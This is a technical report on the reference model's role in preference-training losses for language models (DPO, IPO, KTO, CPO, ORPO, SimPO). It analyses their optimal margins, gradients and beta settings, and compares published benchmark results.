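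$$\hat S_{\text{new}}-\hat S_{\text{ref}}\ge\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\delta_H,$$

where $\hat S$ is the average score, ε is the required improvement and $\delta_H$ is the divergence limit. Otherwise the old reference stays, while the policy keeps training.

The divergence test has two gaps. It compares next-token probabilities along preferred responses already in the data, so it can miss changes in what the model would write on its own. It also measures distance only from the current reference, so a long series of small, accepted steps could take the model far from where it started. Kang and colleagues' limit for image models prevents this by measuring distance from the pretrained model.

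Jeon and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total value lost over $T$ steps compared with always using the best policy of the moment. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

$$T^{\kappa}V_T+T^{1-\kappa/2}\sqrt{\log(T/\delta)}+T^{1-\kappa}+V_T.$$

Here $V_T$ limits how much the true preferences change in total, and κ appears to set how much recent data the learner uses. If $V_T$ stays constant and κ = 2/3, the bound grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound is no longer useful.

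The proof assumes a finite set of possible responses, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a reward that is a linear function of known features. It also assumes that the learner knows $V_T$ in advance and that each policy exactly maximizes its estimated value minus a KL penalty. Jeon and colleagues state that the theorem leaves out the limited set of checkpoints, the estimated KL divergence and the accept-or-reject decision. The bound therefore supports the general idea of a moving reference but does not show whether the two tests work.

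### A different model as the reference

The reference can also be a different model instead of an earlier version of the policy. Liu and colleagues, whose beta sweep on Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 is described earlier in this report, also tried two stronger models as references. The table shows the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for each combination, in percent.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tülu 2 7B after DPO |
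|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tülu 2) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the trained model. Mistral gained 4 points with a reference built on the same base model, but Llama 3, the strongest reference, did not help it. Tülu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3 despite their different tokenizers, but it gained only 0.7 points. The main evidence for their conclusion is therefore Mistral's gain and Tülu 2's poor results with the Mistral reference, which included degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or below.

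When the reference is a different model from the one being trained, the margin no longer starts at zero. At the optimum, the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses in a pair equals the reference's gap plus the optimal margin. At β = 1, which worked best for both models with their most helpful references, that margin is only 1.1 nats when preferences favor one response three to one. Training then mostly moves the policy toward the stronger model's ranking of the responses, which would explain why Mistral ended up almost exactly level with its reference.

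Kim and colleagues found that a reference model's size matters less than whether it has already had preference training. They ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models with three references each. The two models' average benchmark scores were 68.87 and 68.41 with the SFT model as the reference. They were 67.86 and 68.90 with a 70-billion-parameter reference, and 70.13 and 69.72 with a small reference that had already been trained with DPO.

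They also warn that a downloaded model may have trained on the same preference pairs. On UltraFeedback, the average log-probability gap was −38.6 nats for their SFT model and +84.4 nats for a model trained on those pairs. If the second model were the reference for the first, the average margin would start at −123 nats, and DPO would push the policy to reproduce the second model's overfitting.

Combining several references has not worked well so far. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and used seven references with up to 14 billion. They tested two ways of combining them. One adds up a separate DPO loss for each reference, and the other merges the references into one:

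$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\left(\sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{k}(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1},$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. The lowest probability dominates this average. If two equally weighted references give a response log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the merged value is −59.3, so the first reference has almost no influence.

On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, six of the seven single references each led DPO to rank held-out pairs more accurately than any combination did. On UltraFeedback, one combination was slightly more accurate than the single references, within the margin of error, and some others failed because of numerical errors. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that it hardly matters which single reference is used and that most of what the model learns comes from the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this, measured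 something different. Wu and Echarghaoui trained on only 5,000 pairs and measured ranking accuracy, which can stay high even when a model's own answers degenerate, as Tülu 2's did at β = 0.005.

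## How IPO and KTO use the reference

The standard losses for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) both contain the reference model, although people sometimes describe these methods as ways to depend less on it. IPO uses the same margin Δ as DPO and pulls it towards a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. KTO doesn't need paired responses. It scores each response by its own log-ratio of policy to reference probability, and uses the reference again to set the log-ratio that counts as neutral.

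### When all labels agree

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) introduced IPO to fix a weakness that DPO has when annotators always prefer the same response. At DPO's optimum, a pair's margin is the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ divided by β, where $p$ is the fraction of annotators who prefer the chosen response. At $p = 1$ the margin is infinite for any β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however strongly the reference favoured it.

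Annotators rarely agree perfectly, but many datasets show perfect agreement because they have only one label per pair. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer a certain response. A single label favours it 80% of the time, and three labels all favour it 51% of the time. In both cases the labels agree completely, so the DPO loss on them is lowest at an infinite margin. With one label per pair, this is also true for the 20% of pairs whose label contradicts the majority.

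A reward model in RLHF learns from the same labels, and fitting them perfectly would also require infinite differences in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models underfit in practice, partly because developers regularize them. This keeps the differences finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The argument describes the optimum, which real DPO runs do not reach. If the learning rate and the margin's sensitivity to the weights stay constant, SGD at β = 0.1 needs about 145 times as many steps to raise a pair's margin to 100 nats as to 50. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit each other's margins, because the same weights produce all the probabilities. When every label agrees, slow progress and the end of the run therefore limit how far the policy moves, and beta matters only because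 it affects how fast the margin grows.

### The IPO loss

The infinite margin comes from the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximize the average log-odds that the policy's response beats a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds grow fastest near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

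IPO maximizes the probability itself:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. (The paper writes τ for β.) Let $q(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from μ. It takes the place of the reward in the derivation of DPO, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(q(y)/\beta)$, and the optimal margin for two responses is

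$$\Delta = \frac{q(y_w)-q(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, this margin can never exceed 1/β.

Nobody knows $q$, but each label gives a noisy observation of it, equal to 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that regressing the margin on these labels, divided by β, has the same solution as regressing it on the true difference in $q$. Each pair appears in both orders, with a target of 1/β in one and 0 in the other. The average of the two squared errors is

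$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2+\Delta^2\right] = \left(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The target is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. If annotators disagree about a pair, the smaller margin $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ minimizes the expected loss. The table compares the optimal margins at β = 0.1.

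| Annotators who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 5 nats |

The same β therefore allows a much smaller margin in IPO than in DPO, even when annotators disagree, so it makes little sense to copy a value from one method to the other.

Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and annotators always prefer the first. IPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's optimal policy gives it 100% at every β.

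Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this with a policy that had three possible responses and one adjustable score for each. They labelled each pair of responses once, and the three labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was high. All their experiments were toy problems like this one, and they left language models to later work.

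### A gradient that grows as beta falls

The derivative of the IPO loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{IPO}}}{\partial\Delta} = 2\Delta-\frac1\beta.$$

At the start of training, the factor that scales IPO's gradient has size 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. DPO's factor is 0.05 and 0.005 at the same values of beta. Under SGD, lowering beta therefore makes IPO's first steps larger and DPO's smaller. The next table shows one pair at β = 0.1 as its margin changes.

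| Margin (nats) | −50 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO derivative | −0.099 | −0.05 | −0.044 | −0.038 | −0.027 | −0.0007 |
| IPO derivative | −110 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +10 | +90 |

When the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is negative, training raises the margin. DPO's derivative shrinks toward zero as the margin grows but always stays negative. IPO's derivative becomes positive once the margin passes the target, so training lowers the margin back toward the target.

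With plain SGD and constant sensitivity, the margin of a single pair after a given number of steps is the same fraction of its target, 1/(2β), for every β. A lower β therefore always moves the pair further, without the dead zone and the peak that Kruzhilov found for DPO. However, IPO needs a much lower learning rate than DPO. With the sensitivity of 250 and the learning rate of 0.0002 from the earlier DPO example, the first IPO step at β = 0.1 would, to first order, add 125 nats to a margin whose target is 5.

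How the starting gradient depends on β is partly a matter of notation. Kruzhilov uses the plain squared form above and calls the gradient's dependence on β "inverted". Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the final loss by an extra β, which makes the starting gradient 1 at every β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss as $(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$, whose starting gradient is β. All three versions have the same minimum, and Adam largely cancels their different constant factors. In every version, the gradient falls linearly from its starting value to zero at the target.

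### What the fixed target costs

IPO's target margin is finite, so beta limits how far IPO should separate a pair, even if all labels agree. The limit is hard to choose because the same target applies to pairs that may need very different margins.

A small target leaves the reference's larger ranking mistakes uncorrected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still misranks the pair. If the reference gap is −30 nats, a policy that meets the target has a gap of −25 nats at β = 0.1 and +20 nats at β = 0.01. Yang and colleagues measured reference gaps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed, a perfect fit would leave about 41% of the pairs misranked at β = 0.1 and about 12% at β =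 0.01.

A large target avoids this but hardly restrains the policy. At β = 0.001 the target is 500 nats, and a pair with a margin of 50 nats still has 90% of its initial gradient. The loss is therefore nearly linear over the margins that most runs reach, and pairs that the policy has already separated have almost as large a gradient as new ones.

Wrong labels also have more influence in IPO than in DPO. Suppose all annotators agree on a kind of pair, but a data-entry error flips 10% of the labels. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin falls from 5 nats to 4, which does little harm. But at that margin, each correct label pushes the margin up with a gradient of 2, while each flipped label pushes it down with a gradient of 18. In DPO, no pair's gradient with respect to the margin can exceed β, which is twice its value at zero margin. IPO has no such cap, so a few badly mislabelled pairs can dominate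 a batch's gradient.

The target does not limit the KL divergence either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities near the reference's ratio, but does not keep either probability near its reference value. In the earlier example with three answers, the two policies with a margin of 2 nats also have the same IPO loss, although one gives 91% probability to an answer outside the data.

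Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the data cover every response the reference can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample in which the data never include one of three responses. Infinitely many policies then minimize the loss, because nothing determines the probability of the missing response. This can happen in training, as in the toy decision problem of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where both IPO and DPO moved probability to sequences outside the preference pair.

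### How KTO scores a single response

KTO learns from responses that people have individually marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO's reference point is a number that it calculates using the reference model.

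Let $r$ be the log-ratio for one response, $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is desirable,}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{if it is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is meant to be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Training reduces the loss by raising the log-ratios of desirable responses above $z_0$ and lowering those of undesirable ones below it.

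Measuring the KL divergence would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched responses and replace a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

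Estimating $z_0$ this way takes an extra pass through the network and at least two examples per batch. The estimate is also a poor measure of KL, because the responses come from the dataset and do not answer the prompts they are paired with. If the model has already been fine-tuned on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly falls to zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that users can then set $z_0$ to zero to avoid the extra computation. They consider the estimate necessary if the model had no supervised fine-tuning or was fine-tuned on other data.

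The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ stand in for loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Both are 1 by default. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$, are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones.

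This calculation reuses the log-ratios from the first worked example in this report, +2 for the response now labeled desirable and −3 for the one labeled undesirable, with β = 0.1 and both weights at 1. If the two mismatched log-ratios in the batch are +3 and −1, then $z_0$ is 1. The table also shows the results for a $z_0$ of 10.

| | Desirable response, r = +2 | Undesirable response, r = −3 |
|---|---|---|
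| Loss at z₀ = 1 | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| Size of the gradient at z₀ = 1 | 0.0249 | 0.0240 |
| Loss at z₀ = 10 | 0.690 | 0.214 |
| Size of the gradient at z₀ = 10 | 0.0214 | 0.0168 |

KTO's gradient raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. A higher $z_0$, the estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference, makes KTO score desirable responses lower and undesirable ones higher, even if their probabilities haven't changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this stops a policy from making progress by moving far from the reference to make desirable responses more likely, because doing so also raises $z_0$. But they pass no gradient through $z_0$, so it changes only how much weight each response gets in the gradient, and no term in the loss pushes the divergence itself down.

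### Fading gradients at both ends

The derivative of the KTO loss with respect to $r$ has the size

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z=r-z_0,$$

where λ is the weight for the response's label. This is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at λβ/4 when $r$ equals $z_0$. At β = 0.1, it has fallen to half its peak at a distance of 17.6 nats on either side, and to less than 3% of it at 50 nats.

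KTO's gradient shrinks when the policy already agrees with the label, much as DPO's does, but it also shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees. For example, if a desirable response has become 60 nats less probable than under the reference and $z_0$ = 1, its gradient is 0.0002, about a hundredth of the gradient in the worked example. A DPO pair with a margin of −60 nats would have a gradient of 0.0998, close to the maximum of 0.1.

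Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noise, because a response that is very hard for the policy to learn may be mislabeled. But KTO can also ignore hard examples that are labeled correctly. If this happens, they recommend a lower beta and more passes through the data.

Beta sets both the height and the width of the bell, so KTO has a turning point like DPO's. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives $\beta|z|\tanh(\beta|z|/2)=1$, or β|z| ≈ 1.54. Slightly lowering beta shrinks the gradient for responses closer to $z_0$ than this point and enlarges it for responses further away. Unlike in DPO, the enlarged gradients include those of badly misjudged responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest values from 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models after supervised fine-tuning, and from 0.1 to 1 for smaller models without it.

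KTO's optimum is less tied to the reference than DPO's. If a fraction $p$ of labels call a response desirable and both weights are 1, its expected loss is

$$p-(2p-1)\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)).$$

As long as $p$ is above one half, a higher $r$ always lowers this loss, even if only 51% of labels are favourable. Similarly, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when preferences between two responses contradict each other, the optimal KTO policy always gives the response that the majority prefers. In the earlier example with a reference gap of −30 nats, DPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 still favours the minority's choice, while KTO's never produces it.

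They count this as an advantage in the worst case, and it does help fix a bad reference. But it is a drawback when the goal is to keep a model close to a good reference, because the optimum does not depend on the reference's own preferences, whatever the beta. Only fading gradients and the end of training limit how far the policy moves. With IPO, by contrast, the margin stays finite even when every label agrees.

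### KTO without SFT or a reference model

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example and compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama sizes, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the DPO models' answers became much longer and often contained whole invented conversations.

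For the two largest Llama models, KTO alone was about as good as supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO. Later results on newer models were mixed. Skipping supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.6% to 11.3% but lowered its GSM8K score from 60.2% to 57.9%. It raised Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's result on AlpacaEval from 13.0% to 16.6% but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 32.4% to 20.4%. The loss still includes a reference model when supervised fine-tuning is skipped, and the model from which training starts can serve as that reference.

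To do without a reference model, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed a reference that gives every response the same probability. That constant cancels in $r-z_0$, so this version needs no second model in memory. The difference becomes the policy's log-probability for the response plus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π over its responses. A response of typical probability therefore scores about zero. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but subtracting the KL divergence between the policy and a uniform reference gives a plus.)

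They tested it along with other changes to the loss on Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model, with one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives scores in percent. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

| | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
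| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 29.5 |

Removing the reference model lowered all four scores by 1 to 6 points, but the trained model still scored higher than DPO on GSM8K and BBH. This version used $\lambda_D$ = 1.75, and changing that weight to 1.5 or 2 lowered the scores on both benchmarks by several points.

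Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 problems. The 6-point loss from removing the reference model and the 4-point loss from removing $z_0$ could both be due to chance on a test that small. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO is less likely to be.

The log-sigmoid version replaces $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$, as in DPO, so its gradient does not fade for badly misjudged responses. It scored 11 points lower on GSM8K and 9 points lower on BBH, which supports the idea that ignoring such responses helps on UltraFeedback. Kruzhilov's overview of DPO-like losses calls this weaker version KTO.

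KTO also performs well without paired responses. Mistral 7B, trained with KTO on one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant conversations, won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own good answers, against 60.0% when trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so the two methods are about level, although KTO had 72% less data. With Llama 7B, KTO still matched or beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate.

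### Comparisons with equal tuning

Papers differ in how much they tune each method, which makes their rankings unreliable. In the Llama 3 scores that the TR-DPO paper copied from earlier work, IPO and KTO were both about 4 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods more carefully. It trained eight methods from the same SFT models and tried at least six betas for each, mostly with several learning rates, using about 651 GPU-days.

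They did not include KTO, but they included APO-Zero, whose loss for a pair is $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$. Apart from a constant, this is the KTO loss with $z_0 = 0$ and equal weights, applied to both responses, so APO-Zero is the closest available stand-in for KTO after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives each method's best result in percent.

| Test | SFT model | DPO | IPO | APO-Zero |
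|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 2.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| Six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5 7B, average | 22.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5 14B, average | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO scored almost the same on every test. APO-Zero was slightly ahead on the summaries, where nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons, and about 2 points behind on the other tests. The confidence intervals overlap on Arena-Hard, but the gap on mathematics is several times the standard deviation across four seeds (at most 0.35 points). APO-Zero also scored below both DPO and IPO with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

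Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a method compares two responses or scores each one separately. For the 8B model, all four methods that compare responses beat all four that score them separately. If the grouping made no difference, this split would occur by chance in 1 out of 70 cases. They argue that separate scoring also rewards the policy for shifting all its log-ratios for a prompt up or down together, which takes up capacity it could have used to rank difficult pairs. Such a shift does not change the DPO and IPO losses. KTO's $z_0$ could offset a shift shared by all prompts in a batch, but not one specific to a single prompt.

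This difference is absent at the start of training. If both responses of a pair are in the batch, KTO's first gradient has the same direction as DPO's and half its size. The two methods start to behave differently only when the log-ratios grow large enough for the sigmoid's curvature to matter.

The best settings for IPO cast doubt on the practical value of its finite target.

| Training run | Best β for DPO | Best β for IPO | IPO target |
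|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 nats |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 nats |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 nats |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 nats |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 nats |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 nats |

IPO always did best at a beta 2 to 10 times lower than DPO's, which fits its smaller margins at equal beta. In all three UltraFeedback runs, IPO scored best with a target margin of 500 nats. The largest average margin in Kruzhilov's DPO runs on HelpSteer3 was 152 nats, at which a pair would still have 70% of its initial IPO gradient. If margins in these runs were similar, most pairs never came near the target, and the target that distinguishes IPO from DPO hardly affected the best-scoring models. Only the 10-nat target for Qwen2.5 7B in the table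 would have been easy to reach in training, and there IPO scored 0.2 points below DPO.

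## Losses without a reference model

IPO and KTO change how the loss uses the reference model. Reference-free losses leave it out. Without the reference, the margin in the DPO loss becomes the policy's own gap $\delta_\theta$, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\theta).$$

Removing the reference model from the DPO loss is the same as using a reference that gives every response the same probability, because equal reference probabilities cancel. Developers rarely use the resulting loss without additions. Three common methods, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, each add something that partly replaces the reference.

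### Training against a uniform reference

Removing the reference changes which pairs matter from the first step. DPO starts every pair at a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. Without a reference, at β = 0.1, a pair that the SFT model misranks by 30 nats starts with a weight of 0.95, and a pair that it ranks correctly by 30 nats starts with 0.05. (The Hybrid-DPO loss from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* treats misranked pairs in the same way but keeps the reference for the others.)

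Removing the reference model also changes the optimum. If three out of four annotators prefer the chosen response, the reference-free optimum is a gap of 11 nats for both pairs. DPO adds 11 nats to the SFT model's gap, which gives −19 nats for the first pair and +41 nats for the second.

The KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals a constant minus the policy's entropy $H$. Liu and colleagues, who ran the beta sweep on Mistral 7B and Tülu 2, prove that the reference-free loss corresponds to the objective

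$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]+\beta\,H(\pi),$$

known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so the SFT model has no influence on it. Two responses with the same reward are equally probable at this optimum, even if the SFT model would almost never write one of them.

In practice, the policy stays near the SFT model because training starts there and ends early. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, attribute this closeness to a low learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to retain what they know. They acknowledge that a model could still degenerate despite reaching a low loss.

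### What leaving out the reference saves

Counting forward and backward passes, dropping the reference model saves about a quarter of the computation. The reference needs only a forward pass to compute log-probabilities, while the policy also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the added time when it says that the reference doubles both memory use and processing time.

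Meng and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs without a reference model took about 20% less time and 10% less peak memory than DPO. They note that DPO could match the lower memory use by running the reference model separately. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) keeps the reference in its loss because computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance barely affects memory use or speed. Efficiency is therefore a weak argument for a reference-free loss when the dataset is fixed.

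### CPO: a likelihood term

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response:

$$L_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\theta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

In the earlier example with three answers, two policies had the same DPO loss, although one gave 91% of the probability to an answer outside the data. The first term of the CPO loss is also the same for both, 0.588 at β = 0.1. The second term is 0.17 for the policy that favours the chosen answer and 2.49 for the other. CPO therefore penalizes shifting probability away from the chosen answer, which DPO ignores in this example, but it keeps the policy close to the chosen responses rather than to the SFT model.

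Xu and colleagues justify removing the reference by proving that the reference-free loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference, defined as the policy that would produce the chosen responses. The proof is weak support, because shifting the argument of −log σ changes the loss by at most the size of the shift. A similar bound therefore exists for any fixed reference, good or bad.

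CPO was tested on machine translation with ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. Each sentence had three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, chose the best and the worst. The table shows average scores over five language pairs, in both directions.

| | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
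|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Supervised training on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

The same scorers selected the training pairs and graded the results, which could have favoured CPO. But DPO and supervised training had the same advantage and improved translation from English little or not at all. Four bilingual raters also preferred CPO's Chinese-to-English translations to the original model's, giving them an average of 5.16 against 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 6.

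The comparison with DPO is weaker evidence against the reference model. The experiments used the default β of 0.1, and Xu and colleagues found that adding the likelihood term also improved DPO significantly. CPO's lead may come mostly from that term.

### ORPO: an odds ratio and supervised training

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. They found that fine-tuning a small model on chosen responses alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones, since both are plausible answers in a similar style. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) therefore adds a penalty to the supervised loss:

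$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)/(1-\bar p(y_w))}{\bar p(y_l)/(1-\bar p(y_l))}\right),\qquad \bar p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. At an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, $\bar p$ is 0.30 and the odds are 0.43. ORPO has no beta. Its coefficient λ weights the preference term against the supervised term but does not determine the gap at which a pair saturates.

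The preference gradient also contains a factor $1/(1-\bar p)$ for each response. This factor grows with the probability, from 1.1 at $\bar p$ = 0.1 to 10 at $\bar p$ = 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies gradients when the probability is low. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that the preference term is approximately a length-normalized, reference-free DPO loss in which $1/(1-\bar p(y_l))$ acts as beta.

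Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after ORPO training on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Zephyr-β, a Mistral model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, reached 11.0%. The standard errors are about one point, so the difference could be due to chance. Phi-2, a smaller model, scored 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with DPO. DPO on Llama 2 produced answers that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, which suggests a problem with the DPO baseline.

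### SimPO: length and a target margin

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) compares average log-probabilities per token and subtracts a target margin γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m-\gamma),\qquad m=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}.$$

Meng and colleagues used β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6. These betas look much larger than DPO's because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two responses of 200 tokens, a SimPO β of 2 multiplies the total log-probability gap by 0.01.

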